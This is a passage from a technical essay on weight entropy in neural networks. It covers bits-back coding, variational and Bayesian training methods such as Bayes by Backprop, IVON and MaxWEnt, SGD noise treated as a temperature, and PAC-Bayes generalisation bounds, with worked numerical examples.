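1. The sender uses random bits to draw precise weights from q, rounding each to a small tolerance t.
2. She sends the weights using the prior, at a cost of −log p₀(w) − log t per weight.
3. She sends the errors of the network she drew.
4. The receiver reconstructs the correct outputs. He now has the whole training set, so he can run the same learning algorithm and arrive at the same q.
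5. Knowing both q and the weights that arrived, he works out which random bits picked them. There are −log q(w) − log t nats of these, and the sender gets credit for them.

The average net code length is E[log q(w) − log p₀(w)], which is the KL divergence of q from the prior. For a weight with s = 0.1, a prior of standard deviation 1 and a tolerance of 0.001, sending the weight takes 11.3 bits on average and the receiver recovers 8.7 random bits. The net length is 2.6 bits, or 1.81 nats, as in the table. With a tolerance of one millionth, the bits sent and the bits recovered would both rise by about 10, so the net length would stay the same.

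Honkela and Valpola (2004), in *Variational Learning and Bits-Back Coding*, trace bits-back coding to Wallace in 1990. They show that the total message is shortest when q is the exact posterior. Any other q makes it longer by the KL divergence between q and the posterior.

### Less information means more entropy

Hinton and van Camp's penalty on the information in the weights is nearly the same as de Mathelin and colleagues' reward for the weights' entropy. The two can look opposed because information theory often uses entropy as a measure of information.

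The information that Hinton and van Camp penalise is what the receiver has to learn about the weights beyond what he already knows from the prior. It equals C(q, p₀) − H(q), so for a fixed C(q, p₀), more entropy means less information. H(q) determines how many random bits are credited against the length of the message. If a weight is centred on zero and its prior has standard deviation 1, widening its distribution from s = 0.1 to s = 0.5 adds 2.3 bits of entropy and cuts its information from 2.6 bits to less than half a bit. *Bayesian Compression for Deep Learning* (2017) notes that an infinitely precise weight has an entropy of minus infinity, so it would take infinitely many bits to describe.

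Increasing entropy and reducing information conflict when q becomes wider than the prior. Going from s = 1 to s = 3 adds another 1.1 nats of entropy but also 2.9 nats of information, because the prior is more concentrated near zero.

*Minimal Random Code Learning* (2018) points out that the sender gets this saving only if she transmits the training outputs as well as the weights, and that it is unclear whether the same saving is possible for weights alone. An engineer who puts a trained network on a phone has no reason to send the training labels, which helps explain why file compression usually aims for low histogram entropy instead.

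### An experiment with 105 molecules

Hinton and van Camp tried their method on a task with very little data, predicting how effective peptide molecules are from 128 numbers describing each one. They trained on 105 molecules and tested on 420. Their network had four hidden units and 521 weights, about five per training example, so it could easily memorise the training set. The table gives the squared error on the test molecules, relative to the error from always guessing the mean.

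| Method | Relative error |
|---|---|
| Network, no noise and no penalty | 0.967 |
| Network, noisy weights with the information penalty | 0.286 |
| Network, weight decay tuned on training data | 0.317 |
| Network, weight decay tuned on test data | 0.291 |
| Linear regression, no penalty | 35.6 |
| Linear regression, penalty tuned on test data | 0.291 |

Some penalty was clearly necessary, but the case for this particular one is weaker. It beat fairly tuned weight decay by 0.031 on one data set, and the 0.286 comes from the run with the lowest objective value out of five. A linear model did almost as well with a penalty tuned on the test data, which Hinton and van Camp call cheating, so the hidden units may have contributed little. They describe the results as preliminary.

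When they applied the full penalty from the start, training quickly made all the weights equal and negative, and the network gave the mean answer for every molecule. They avoided this by multiplying the penalty by 0.05 at first and raising the multiplier to 1 in stages. But the network that always gave the mean had a shorter total description than any of the good ones, so the objective itself favoured it. They called this "a serious embarrassment" for either the principle or their way of describing the weights.

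Their way of describing the weights is somewhat suspect. They learned the prior, a mixture of five Gaussians, from the same data as the weights, and did not count the bits needed to send it. If all the weights are equal, one of the five Gaussians can concentrate on the shared value, so that the weights take very few bits to send. They also note that independent noise overestimates the information in weights whose uncertainties are correlated, which would tend to penalise a network that uses its inputs. Neither point shows that exact Bayesian inference would have had the same problem, but the problem has recurred with larger networks. *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models* (2018) found that the models with the shortest variational codes had lower test accuracy on MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR (small photographs) than models trained in the usual way.

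### Sampling instead of exact integrals

Hinton and van Camp could calculate the expected error exactly only for a network with one hidden layer and linear outputs. Eighteen years later, Graves's *Practical Variational Inference for Neural Networks* attributed the method's lack of use to the difficulty of solving such integrals over the weights. Graves instead drew weights at random from q and estimated the average loss and its gradients from the draws, which works for almost any network.

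He tested it on a recurrent network with 139,536 weights that transcribed recordings into phonemes, the basic sounds of speech. His comparison separates the effects of the different parts of the free energy.

| Weights | Prior | Phoneme error |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed values | Uniform | 27.1% |
| Fixed values | Gaussian (weight decay) | 27.4% |
| Gaussian, one fixed width | Uniform | 25.4% |
| Gaussian, one fixed width | Gaussian, learned | 24.7% |
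| Gaussian, learned widths | Gaussian, learned | 23.8% |

The entropy can't change when the widths are fixed, so the entropy term has an effect only in the last row, where the widths are learned. Adding noise of a fixed width reduced the error by 1.7 points compared with ordinary training, and learning the prior reduced it by another 0.7. Learning the width of each weight reduced it by 0.9 more. Graves gives no error bars, so the smaller differences may be partly luck. The network with learned widths also didn't need early stopping, the usual practice of halting training when performance on held-out data gets worse.

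The weights in Graves's network carried about half a bit of information each on average. A weight centred on zero would carry that much if its standard deviation were a little under half the prior's. Graves removed the 78% of weights whose means were smallest relative to their standard deviations, then retrained the rest to an error of 23.3%.

*Weight Uncertainty in Neural Networks* (Blundell, Cornebise and colleagues, 2015) introduced Bayes by Backprop, an algorithm with better gradient estimates. Graves's gradients for the widths had relied on an approximation to the curvature of the loss. The new gradients were correct on average and allowed priors for which the divergence has no convenient formula.

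On MNIST, with two hidden layers of 1,200 units each, Bayes by Backprop with a Gaussian prior had an error rate of 2.04%, compared with 1.88% for ordinary training. Replacing that prior with a mixture of a wide and a very narrow Gaussian, both centred on zero, reduced the error to 1.32%, about the same as the 1.36% from dropout, which switches off random units during training. The mixture prior allows a few large weights while keeping most close to zero.

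Both cases used the same form of q and the same formula for its entropy, and differed only in the cross-entropy with the prior. So this experiment is evidence that a good prior helps, and it suggests that an entropy reward at T = 1/n isn't enough by itself to improve accuracy. In the speech results, by contrast, a plain Gaussian prior worked well, though its mean and width adapted during training. Blundell and colleagues found that learning the prior made their results worse, because the prior quickly fitted the poor weights at the start of training.

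### What people use now

Most networks still have a single set of weights. Their training often includes weight decay, which penalises distance from a prior but doesn't reward entropy. The free energy is still a standard objective for learning a distribution over weights. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) lists Graves's method and Bayes by Backprop among the practical variational schemes, and notes that Bayes by Backprop doubles the number of parameters to learn and adds a lot of computation.

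Neither method scaled well as networks grew. Shen, Daheim and colleagues (2024), in *Variational Learning is Effective for Large Deep Networks*, introduced an optimiser, IVON, that minimises the variational objective directly with about as much computation as Adam, a standard optimiser. They usually weight the loss by the number of training examples, which corresponds to T = 1/n. On ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, IVON reached 77.5% accuracy when averaging 64 networks drawn from q, and 77.3% with the mean weights alone. AdamW (Adam with weight decay) reached 75.2% and plain stochastic gradient descent 76.6%, so most of the gain came from how the network was trained rather than from averaging. They also trained a version of the language model GPT-2 with 773 million weights, which predicted text slightly better than the AdamW version.

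Since then researchers have used IVON to adapt language models. *Improving LoRA with Variational Learning* (2025) substitutes it for AdamW in LoRA, which fine-tunes a model by training a small number of additional weights. Venkatkrishna, Daheim and Gurevych (2026), in *Parameter Exploration for RLVR via Variational Learning*, use it in reinforcement learning, where a language model practises problems whose answers a program can check. They describe the objective as entropy-regularised. Drawing several sets of weights from q makes the model try more varied solutions, and this raised the average score on six mathematics benchmarks from 43.0 to 44.0 for one model with 7 billion weights and from 45.4 to 46.9 for another. The standard errors are about 0.5 and 0.4, so only the second gain is clearly larger than chance variation. Work of this kind commonly uses T = 10⁻⁹, which keeps the noise on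 the weights small.

Mean-field methods did less well in a recent comparison by Cheng, Odgers and Fortuin (2026), *Prior Choice and the Cold Posterior Effect in Practical Bayesian Neural Networks*, which tested seven ways of approximating the posterior on three image data sets. Bayes by Backprop and IVON performed worst, even at their best temperatures. Replacing the Gaussian prior with one of three heavier-tailed ones made little difference, which is hard to reconcile with the prior's large effect on MNIST in 2015. One possible reason is that Blundell and colleagues tuned the widths of their prior on validation data, whereas Cheng and colleagues kept theirs fixed. Cheng and colleagues also did only a small search over training settings and used much smaller problems than ImageNet, so their results don't rule out IVON performing well at scale.

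Cheng and colleagues recommend starting with an ensemble, a group of networks trained side by side, in which a repulsive force keeps the members apart. This approach still uses the free energy. In the version they favour, each network moves towards higher posterior density and away from places where the other networks are crowded together. The second movement is the gradient of the entropy term, with a handful of networks approximating q.

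## How is weight entropy raised in an actual network?

One way to raise weight entropy is to add random noise to the weights of a trained network and learn how much noise each weight can take. De Mathelin and colleagues' algorithm Maximum Weight Entropy (MaxWEnt), published in its final version in 2025, does this. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the basic training algorithm, also spreads the weights, though not by design. It estimates each step from a small random batch of examples, so if the learning rate, which sets the size of the steps, stays constant, the weights keep jittering instead of settling. Many researchers treat this jitter as a temperature. Some optimisers instead reward local entropy, the log of a loss-weighted volume around the current weights.

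### Learning how much noise each weight can take

MaxWEnt gives each weight a centre and a width:

w_k = w̄_k + φ_k z_k

The centre w̄_k comes from ordinary training, φ_k is the width, and z_k is a random number with mean 0 and variance 1, either Gaussian or uniform. The objective is

E[L(w̄ + φz)] − λ Σ log φ_k²

For Gaussian noise, λ is half the temperature T. The procedure goes like this:

1. Train a network in the usual way, and keep its weights w̄ fixed from then on.
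2. Give every weight a width close to zero, so that the sampled networks start out almost identical to the trained one.
3. Draw a random batch of training examples and a random z for every weight.
4. Run the network with weights w̄ + φz on the batch, subtract λ Σ log φ_k² from its loss, and take a gradient step on the widths alone.
5. Repeat the last two steps until the loss on held-out validation data has risen as far as the user will allow.
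6. To make a prediction, draw several fresh vectors z and average the outputs of the resulting networks.

A single draw of z per step is enough to estimate the gradient. For the width φ_k of weight k, the gradient is z_k g_k − 2λ/φ_k, where g_k is the slope of the loss with respect to that weight at the sampled weights. The second term always pushes the width up. The first term is noisy, but when moving the weight in either direction raises the loss, it is large on average and pushes the width down.

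In De Mathelin and colleagues' tests, Bayesian networks were much less sensitive to the width of the prior when the centres were fixed at the trained weights. They compared a narrow Gaussian prior (variance 0.1) with an extremely wide one (variance 10¹⁰), which comes close to a pure entropy reward. When the held-out region lay between two groups of training data, the wide prior worsened the validation NLL from −0.17 to 0.63 if the centres could move, but only from −0.36 to −0.34 if they were fixed.

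The extra training takes fairly little computation. In a benchmark of image classifiers, training the widths took 20 passes through the data. Prediction takes more computation, since each sampled network needs its own run. The image classifiers used 10 sampled networks, and small regression problems used 50.

### The widths in linear regression

With squared error and a linear model, MaxWEnt arrives at the variance λ/a² given earlier. Independent noise on weight k adds a_k²φ_k² to the average loss, where a_k² is the mean square of feature k, so each weight has its own small objective:

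a_k²φ_k² − λ log φ_k²

Setting the derivative with respect to φ_k² to zero gives a_k² − λ/φ_k² = 0, so

φ_k² = λ/a_k²

In the two-weight regression, λ = 0.04 gives variances of 0.01 and 4, as in the Gibbs distribution at T = 0.08.

The variance of the prediction at an input (x₁, x₂) is 0.01x₁² + 4x₂². A typical training input such as (2, 0.1) has variance 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.08. The input (0, 1) has variance 4, fifty times as much, although it is closer to the origin. The second feature was never near 1 in training, so the data hardly constrain the weight that multiplies it.

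Inputs far from the training data don't always have higher predictive variance, though. Suppose the first feature was always 2 or −2 in training and the second always 0.1 or −0.1. The input (0, 0) is unlike any training example, but its predictive variance is zero because the noise is multiplied by zero.

### Weak neurons as detectors

Inside a deep network, the activations of one layer are the features of the next. De Mathelin and colleagues extend the formula to fully connected networks with squared error. For a weight running from neuron k to a neuron in the next layer, they get

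φ² = σ²/(b a_k²)

where a_k² is the mean square activation of neuron k on the training data, b is the number of neurons in the layer, and σ² is the total noise variance that reaches the receiving neuron. Each receiving neuron has a noise budget, which its incoming weights share equally, so a weight from a quiet neuron gets a larger width.

Suppose one neuron typically has an activation of 1 on training images and another has 0.1. The distributions of the weights leaving the second neuron are ten times as wide as those leaving the first. If an unfamiliar image raises the second neuron's activation to 1, the noise it passes on has a hundred times its usual variance. The sampled networks then disagree, so a weakly activated neuron can reveal unfamiliar inputs. The extreme case is a neuron that is always inactive in training, like the toy network's second input.

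This works only if unfamiliar inputs activate the quiet neurons. An unfamiliar image that activates the same neurons as familiar images, by similar amounts, will get roughly the same variance as they do.

The deep-network formula is weaker than the one for linear regression. Both a_k² and σ² depend on the widths, so the formula can't be used to calculate the solution, and de Mathelin and colleagues present it as an explanation. Its proof also needs the activation functions to preserve the ordering of certain averages. The ReLU function, which outputs zero for negative inputs, does this if its inputs are independent Gaussians centred on zero, but the inputs in a trained network may not be. They checked the pattern in a small classifier with three layers of 100 neurons, and the learned widths were roughly inversely proportional to the activations in all three layers. The pattern was weaker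 in a standard Bayesian network, especially in the last two layers.

### Adding noise along the right directions

When neurons are correlated, independent noise leaves the weight entropy lower than it could be. For example, suppose two features each have a mean square of 1 and a correlation of 0.99, so they almost always rise and fall together in training. With λ = 0.04, independent noise gives each weight a variance of 0.04. The ordinary input (1, 1) and the very unusual input (1, −1) then get the same predictive variance, 0.08.

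We can instead measure the weights along two new axes, one for the sum of the features and one for their difference. The inputs' mean squares along these axes are 1.99 and 0.01, so the best noise variances are 0.02 and 4. The output variance is then 0.04 for the input (1, 1) and 8 for (1, −1). The average training loss is the same as before, but the weight entropy is 1.96 nats higher.

De Mathelin and colleagues do this for every layer with a singular value decomposition (SVD), which finds the uncorrelated combinations of a set of correlated quantities, and call the result MaxWEnt-SVD. They prove that in linear regression it has at least as much entropy as the independent version at the same average loss. The losses agree because each direction adds λ to the average loss in either version. The entropy comparison follows from Hadamard's inequality, by which the product of the mean squares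 along the uncorrelated axes can't exceed the product along the original ones. With Gaussian noise, the SVD version recovers the full Gibbs distribution for linear regression, including its tilted ellipsoid shape.

In a one-dimensional regression with a network of three 100-neuron layers, the average of log φ² after 125 rounds of training was −0.03 for the SVD version and −2.51 for the independent version. These averages correspond to typical widths of about 0.99 and 0.29.

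The SVD requires one pass of the training data through the network and one decomposition per layer, after which the axes stay fixed. A matrix multiplication at every training step adds more computation. It takes about b³ operations for a layer of b neurons, compared with Bb² to run a batch of B examples through the layer, so training takes about twice as long if b and B are similar. Learning every correlation between weights directly would be much more demanding, since a million weights form about a trillion ordered pairs. De Mathelin and colleagues had not yet developed the SVD version for convolutional layers, which are common in image networks.

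They also suggest centring the noise on several trained networks instead of one. If the noise distributions around five networks don't overlap, the combined distribution has only log 5 ≈ 1.6 nats more entropy than the individual ones have on average. In a network with 20,300 weights, widening the noise on every weight by 0.008% would add as much. Yet in their tests five centres detected unfamiliar inputs noticeably better than one, so the entropy gain is a poor measure of what the extra networks contribute.

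### What the experiments really maximise

In their experiments, de Mathelin and colleagues replaced log φ² with √φ², which is just φ. The logarithm's slope is 2/φ, or about 300 at a starting width of φ = 0.0067, and they found that the first training steps pushed the widths too far. The slope of φ is 1 everywhere, so training is more stable.

The substitute also changes the best width, which in linear regression becomes φ = λ/(2a²). This is inversely proportional to a² rather than a, so in the two-weight example the second weight's distribution is 400 times as wide as the first's instead of 20 times. If we choose λ to give the same excess loss of 0.08 as before, the variances are about 0.00005 and 8, and the entropy is 2.3 nats lower than that of the Gibbs distribution. The substitute therefore still puts the widest noise on the least-used weights, but it exaggerates the differences in width.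 The propositions about maximum entropy apply to the logarithm and only loosely to the networks in the experiments, and even more loosely once early stopping is taken into account.

The reported setting is λ = 10, but according to a footnote, the entropy term is divided by d, the number of weights. The real multiplier is therefore 10/d, or about 0.0005 for the 20,300-weight network. With the square-root substitute, the reward is 10 times the average width, so increasing the average width by 0.01 offsets an increase of 0.1 in the loss.

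Using 10/d in the logarithmic formula would be a mistake, because each weight in a linear regression would add 10/d to the average loss. The total added would be 10 whatever the size of the model, whereas always guessing the mean gives a loss of 1 when the answers are scaled to have variance 1.

In practice, the width of the distribution depends heavily on the stopping rule. De Mathelin and colleagues save the widths only while the validation loss stays below that of the original network plus two standard errors. With 1,000 validation examples whose losses have a standard deviation of 1, two standard errors is 0.063, and with 100,000 examples it would be ten times smaller. The stopping rule supplies the loss target that the maximum-entropy principle does not specify, and it makes the width depend somewhat on the amount of data again, though on the validation data rather than the training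 data.

They chose λ mainly to make the entropy rise quickly without destabilising training. In three tasks of counting vehicles in traffic-camera images, they tried values from 0.1/d to 1,000/d. The entropy at the stopping point was highest with 100/d in all three. With 1,000/d, the training loss fluctuated badly, and the validation loss crossed its limit before the widths had grown as far as they did with 100/d.

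### Learning rate as temperature

SGD spreads weights through the randomness of its batches. Take one weight at distance u from its best value, with loss a²u². The full gradient is 2a²u. A batch of B examples gives this plus random noise with variance c/B, where c is the variance of the gradient from one example to the next. With learning rate η, the update is

u → u − η(2a²u + noise)

The pull towards the minimum shrinks the variance of u by a fraction of about 4ηa² per step, if η is small. The noise adds η²c/B. The two balance when the variance is ηc/(4a²B). A Gibbs distribution at temperature T would have variance T/(2a²), so they match if

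T = ηc/(2B)

Park, Lucini and Aarts (2025), in *Phase diagram and eigenvalue dynamics of stochastic gradient descent*, use the ratio of learning rate to batch size as a temperature for networks with several layers, so doubling the learning rate or halving the batch size doubles it. In their simulations, a network whose temperature was too high never learned, because the fluctuations dominated. They caution that a network in training is not in equilibrium, whereas the physical systems they compare it to usually are.

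Mandt, Hoffman and Blei (2017), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference*, proposed using the random movement of the weights in SGD to approximate a Bayesian posterior. With a constant learning rate, SGD first moves towards an optimum and then bounces around near it. The distribution of the weights in this second phase can serve as the approximation.

### When is the result a Gibbs distribution?

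With several weights, the calculation gives a Gibbs distribution only if the noise has the same strength in every direction. Chaudhari and Soatto (2017) showed in *Stochastic gradient descent performs variational inference* that with unequal noise, SGD still minimises an average energy minus a temperature times the entropy. The energy is then generally not the training loss but another function of the weights, Φ(w), which depends on both the loss and the gradient noise. Chaudhari (2020) compared this in talk slides with the equal-noise case, where the energy is the loss itself.

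In the two-weight regression, the gradient for weight k on one example is proportional to its feature x_k, so the gradient noise is stronger for the weight with the larger feature. The noise variance c and the curvature of the loss are both proportional to a². These effects cancel, and for a small learning rate both weights end up with the same variance, η/B times the variance of the noise in the answers. The function Φ then has the same curvature in every direction, although the loss curves much more steeply in one direction than in the other.

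Here are three distributions for this regression, all with an average excess loss of 0.08.

| Source of the spread | Variance of w₁ | Variance of w₂ | Entropy (nats) | Predictive variance at (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MaxWEnt, logarithm | 0.01 | 4 | 1.23 | 4 |
| MaxWEnt, square root | 0.00005 | 7.98 | −1.08 | 7.98 |
| SGD noise | 0.01995 | 0.01995 | −1.08 | 0.01995 |

Of the three, only SGD noise fails to flag the unfamiliar input. It uses nearly all of the allowed loss varying the first weight, which the data constrain tightly, and barely varies the second.

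In real networks, the gradient noise is even further from being equal in all directions. Chaudhari and Soatto found that its covariance matrix can have a rank as small as 1% of its dimension, so the noise acts in only a small fraction of the directions in weight space. They also found that SGD in deep networks tends to move along closed loops instead of jittering randomly around a minimum.

### Measuring the temperature of SGD

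In *SGD as Free Energy Minimization* (2025), Sadrtdinov, Klimov and colleagues tested whether SGD with a constant learning rate minimises E[L] − T·H in real networks. They trained convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 for 1.6 million steps with batches of 128. Normalisation layers made the output depend only on the direction of the weight vector, but the vector's length would still affect how far each step turned it, so they fixed the length at 1 to keep the effective learning rate constant.

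The average loss was easy to measure. To estimate the entropy, they took 1,000 weight vectors along the training path and used the distances between near neighbours. This gives the entropy up to an unknown constant, which is enough for comparing learning rates. They defined the temperature at each learning rate as the slope dU/dS, the change in average loss U divided by the change in entropy S between neighbouring learning rates.

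In a small network that could not fit all the training data, loss, entropy and temperature all rose with the learning rate. This fits the hypothesis, but the test is lenient. Because of how the temperature is defined, the free energy has a minimum at the right learning rate almost automatically, as long as the temperature rises steadily. The test also compares SGD's distribution only with those SGD reaches at other learning rates. In the two-weight regression, SGD would pass, since its measured temperature is 0.08 and rises smoothly with the learning rate, even though its distribution has 2.3 nats less entropy than the best one with the same loss. So the experiment shows that loss and entropy trade off along a regular curve, but not that SGD finds the highest entropy available at a given loss.

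The entropy estimates also have problems. They use a thousand points, which is very few in a space with many thousands of dimensions, and Sadrtdinov and colleagues acknowledge that their estimator may be biased.

A wider network, which could fit every training example, behaved in the same way at moderate learning rates. At low learning rates, its loss and entropy both kept falling and the estimated temperature drifted towards zero. This is probably because the gradient from each example is zero at weights that fit every example perfectly, so the noise shrinks towards zero as training approaches them.

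Sadrtdinov and colleagues illustrate this on the surface of a sphere, where each training example has zero loss along one great circle. Two great circles always cross, so with two examples SGD can settle at a crossing, where both losses are zero. A third great circle generally misses the crossing, so with three examples SGD keeps moving. The results for their wide network were less clear. When it trained on all 50,000 images, the batch gradients shrank more slowly than the full gradient, and the two shrank at about the same rate only with much smaller training sets. Finding out whether the noise would eventually vanish would have taken an impractical number of steps.

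SGD is a limited source of weight entropy. A network large enough to memorise its training data can lose nearly all of the spread in its weights at a low learning rate, and common training schedules lower the learning rate towards the end. MaxWEnt does not depend on gradient noise, so it can widen the weight distribution of such a network after training.

### Weights as an ideal gas

Sadrtdinov, Lobacheva and colleagues (2025), in *Can Stationary Distributions of Scale-Invariant Neural Networks Be Described by the Thermodynamics...*, later added weight decay. They again used networks whose output depends only on the direction of the weights, but let the length r of the weight vector change. In such a network the gradient is always at right angles to the weight vector, so by Pythagoras's theorem every gradient step makes the vector a little longer, while weight decay makes it shorter. The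 two effects balance when r is proportional to the fourth root of η/κ, where η is the learning rate and κ is the strength of weight decay. Raising κ by a factor of 16 halves the length.

The balance has the form of the ideal gas law, pV = RT, with pressure p = κ, volume V = r²/2, R = (d − 1)/2 and a temperature T set by the gradient noise. If the noise is equal in all directions, the distribution over weight directions is a Gibbs distribution in the training loss. In a simulation with three weights and artificial noise of this kind, the average loss, entropy and length all closely matched the theory.

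They then trained a narrow version of ResNet-18, a standard image network, with 43,692 weights. The length followed the prediction except at large learning rates and strong weight decay. They also checked a Maxwell relation, a type of equation that physicists use to work out changes in entropy from quantities that are easier to measure:

∂S/∂log η − ∂S/∂log κ = (d − 1)/2

The two sides agreed to within about 3%, but this supports the gas analogy less than it appears to. If the learning rate is multiplied by 4 and the weight decay is divided by 4, SGD takes the weights through exactly the same directions, with every weight vector twice as long. The entropy rises by (d − 1) log 2, about 30,000 nats, as the relation requires. This increase follows from the update rule whether or not the noise is equal in all directions, and it doesn't change any predictions.

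Other parts of the analogy also fail in the real network. The noise is unequal, so the energy is the unknown function Φ instead of the loss, and Sadrtdinov and colleagues could not test directly whether SGD minimises the free energy. The noise strength also varied with the training settings, although the theory treats it as constant. At the strongest weight decay, raising the learning rate from 0.1 to about 0.3 lowered the calculated temperature. Sadrtdinov and colleagues suggest that a model of a real gas, whose molecules interact, might fit better.

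Ziyin, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Thermodynamic Irreversibility of Training Algorithms*, argue that calling the learning rate a temperature can be misleading. The learning rate η multiplies both the gradient and the noise, whereas heating a physical system increases only the random motion. Finite steps also add a term of approximately (η/4)|∇L|² to what training minimises, which favours regions where the gradients are small. In a network with many minima, a higher learning rate can therefore move the weights to a region with smaller gradients.

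They tested this on a two-layer Transformer that learned to reverse sequences of 16 symbols. After 1,000 steps they raised or lowered the learning rate fivefold. The Transformer's updates fluctuated less at the higher rate, while a simple linear model's fluctuated more. This small experiment doesn't contradict Sadrtdinov and colleagues, because it used the Adam optimiser and measured the size of the updates, whereas they used plain SGD, waited until the loss had stabilised and measured the spread of the weights. But someone who raises the learning rate to increase weight entropy can't assume that the fluctuations will grow in proportion, or at all.

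## Why might higher weight entropy improve generalisation?

Widening a weight distribution usually makes it fit the training data a little worse, so the extra entropy must help in some other way. PAC-Bayes bounds give the main theoretical reason to expect a benefit. They are upper limits on the error that networks drawn from a weight distribution will make on new data. The limit is lower when the distribution has a smaller KL divergence from a prior, so if the distribution is much narrower than the prior, raising its entropy lowers the limit. Hinton and van Camp's message-length argument includes the same KL penalty, but a short message doesn't by itself limit the error on unseen examples.

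### A limit on the test error

PAC stands for "probably approximately correct". Suppose that the loss on each example lies between 0 and 1, for instance 1 for a mistake and 0 for a right answer. Let L(w) be the training loss, as before, and R(w) the expected loss of the same network on a new example. Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026), in *Bound to Disagree*, give a standard version of the bound, which McAllester proved and Maurer tightened in 2004. With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the n training examples, every weight distribution q satisfies

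E[R(w)] ≤ E[L(w)] + √[(KL(q‖p₀) + log(2√n/δ)) / 2n]

The left side is the average test error of networks drawn from q, which we can't observe directly. The first term on the right is their average training error, which we can estimate by drawing some networks. The square root is an allowance for overfitting. It grows with the distance of q from the prior p₀ and shrinks as the number of examples grows. The logarithm loosens the bound when we require a smaller δ, the probability of drawing a training set for which the inequality fails.

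For n = 60,000 and δ = 0.05, the logarithm is only 9.2 nats. If the KL divergence is 5,000 nats, the allowance is √(5,009/120,000) ≈ 0.20. If the drawn networks get 3% of the training examples wrong, we can then be 95% confident that their average error on new examples is at most about 23%. At a KL divergence of about 120,000 nats, the allowance reaches 1 and the bound becomes vacuous, because any classifier satisfies it. For a network with a million weights, the KL divergence must therefore average less than about 0.12 nats per weight for the bound to be informative.

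The bound covers every q at once, so we can choose q after seeing the data, but the prior p₀ has to be fixed beforehand. Otherwise we could train a network, set p₀ equal to q and get a KL divergence of zero. The allowance would then be 0.009 for any q, including one whose networks had memorised random labels. The prior doesn't have to be a sensible belief, though. A bad one makes the KL divergence large, but the inequality still holds.

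### Widening the weights

In an invented example with 10,000 weights, the prior for each weight is a Gaussian with standard deviation 1, and q has the same centres but standard deviation s. Suppose the networks drawn from q have a training error of 0.01 + 0.4s², with n and δ as before.

| s | KL (nats) | Allowance | Training error | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 18,076 | 0.388 | 0.014 | 0.402 |
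| 0.2 | 11,294 | 0.307 | 0.026 | 0.333 |
| 0.5 | 3,181 | 0.163 | 0.110 | 0.273 |
| 0.7 | 1,017 | 0.092 | 0.206 | 0.298 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.009 | 0.410 | 0.419 |

Raising s from 0.1 to 0.2 adds about one percentage point of training error and lowers the allowance by eight. Past about 0.5, the training error rises faster than the allowance falls. At s = 1 the weights are draws from the prior, so the network has learned nothing and has almost no risk of overfitting.

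Differentiating the square root gives the amount of training error that one nat offsets, 1/(4n × allowance), which plays the part of the temperature T. For an allowance of 0.20 and 60,000 examples, it is about 0.00002, close to the Bayesian 1/n of 0.000017. The two are equal when the allowance is 0.25. The comparison is loose because the Bayesian temperature applies to the negative log-likelihood and this one to a loss between 0 and 1.

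### The Gibbs distribution again

A different form of the bound, due to the mathematician Olivier Catoni, has no square root. Alquier (2021) proves it in *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds*. For any temperature T fixed in advance, with probability at least 1 − δ, every q satisfies

E[R(w)] ≤ E[L(w)] + T·KL(q‖p₀) + T·log(1/δ) + 1/(8nT)

Only the first two terms on the right depend on q, and the Gibbs distribution minimises their sum. With a uniform prior, that sum is the maximum-entropy objective E[L] − T·H(q) plus a constant.

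This case for the entropy penalty assumes only a bounded loss and training examples drawn independently from the same distribution as the new ones, so it doesn't depend on Jaynes's argument about assuming as little as possible. Catoni developed the theory at length in *Pac-Bayesian Supervised Classification: The Thermodynamics of Statistical Learning* (2007), and Tong Zhang published related work in 2006.

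The proof is short:

1. Take one fixed network. Its training loss averages n independent examples, so it is rarely far below the true loss. Hoeffding's inequality puts a number on this: over all possible training sets, exp((R − L)/T) averages at most exp(1/(8nT²)).
2. Average this over networks drawn from the prior. The same limit applies, because the prior doesn't depend on the training set and the two averages can swap places.
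3. Switch from the prior to q. For any function h of the weights, E[h] under q minus KL(q‖p₀) is at most the logarithm of the prior average of exp(h). Here h is (R − L)/T.
4. A positive quantity with an average of at most 1 exceeds 1/δ with probability at most δ. Taking logarithms and multiplying by T gives the bound.

The second step is the one that fails if the prior depends on the data.

The last term of the bound, 1/(8nT), grows as T falls. At the Bayesian temperature T = 1/n it is 1/8 for any n, and below T = 1/(8n) it is more than 1. The bound therefore doesn't support the common practice of training at temperatures far below 1/n. But it holds for every q, so one could still train at a low temperature and evaluate the bound at a higher one.

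With a KL divergence of 5,000 nats and 60,000 examples, the bound is tightest at T ≈ 0.00002. T has to be fixed before training, when we don't yet know the KL divergence. But we can try 100 candidate temperatures and divide δ among them, which adds only log 100 ≈ 4.6 nats to the 5,000.

The boundedness requirement matters more in practice. The negative log-likelihood that networks usually minimise has no upper limit, so people who want a generalisation bound on it have to change the network's output probabilities to keep them away from zero. Bazinet and colleagues cap the loss this way at about 9.2 for ten classes.

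### Charging more for the early layers

Catoni's bound puts the same price on every nat, whichever layer it comes from. Asadi and Abbe (2020), in *Maximum Multiscale Entropy and Neural Network Regularization*, generalise the penalty to several scales. They add up the KL divergences of nested groups of layers: the whole network, then everything but the last layer, and so on down to the first layer alone. Each divergence has its own coefficient. For a network with two layers, w₁ and w₂, the objective is

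E[L] + T₁·KL(q(w₁, w₂)‖p₀(w₁, w₂)) + T₂·KL(q(w₁)‖p₀(w₁))

The divergence of both layers together equals that of the first layer plus the average divergence of the second given the first. The penalty per nat is therefore T₁ + T₂ for the first layer and only T₁ for the second.

The solution takes four steps:

1. Form the ordinary Gibbs distribution over both layers at temperature T₁.
2. Average over the second layer, which leaves a distribution over the first.
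3. Raise that distribution to the power T₁/(T₁ + T₂), raise the prior to the power T₂/(T₁ + T₂), multiply them and normalise. This pulls the first layer towards the prior.
4. Draw the first layer from the result, then draw the second from the Gibbs distribution of step 1, given the first.

With T₂ = 0, the multiscale distribution is the ordinary Gibbs distribution. With a very large T₂, the first layer stays random and only the second layer learns, as in random-feature training. Asadi and Abbe prove a tighter guarantee for the multiscale distribution than for the ordinary Gibbs distribution, starting from a mutual-information bound related to the PAC-Bayes bound. In their simulation, a deeper "student" network learned from data generated by a shallow "teacher" network, and the multiscale distribution did better than both special cases. This is expected, because both are settings of the same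 method and a well-chosen T₂ can't do worse than either. The simulation is too small to show whether large networks would benefit.

### The first useful bound for a deep network

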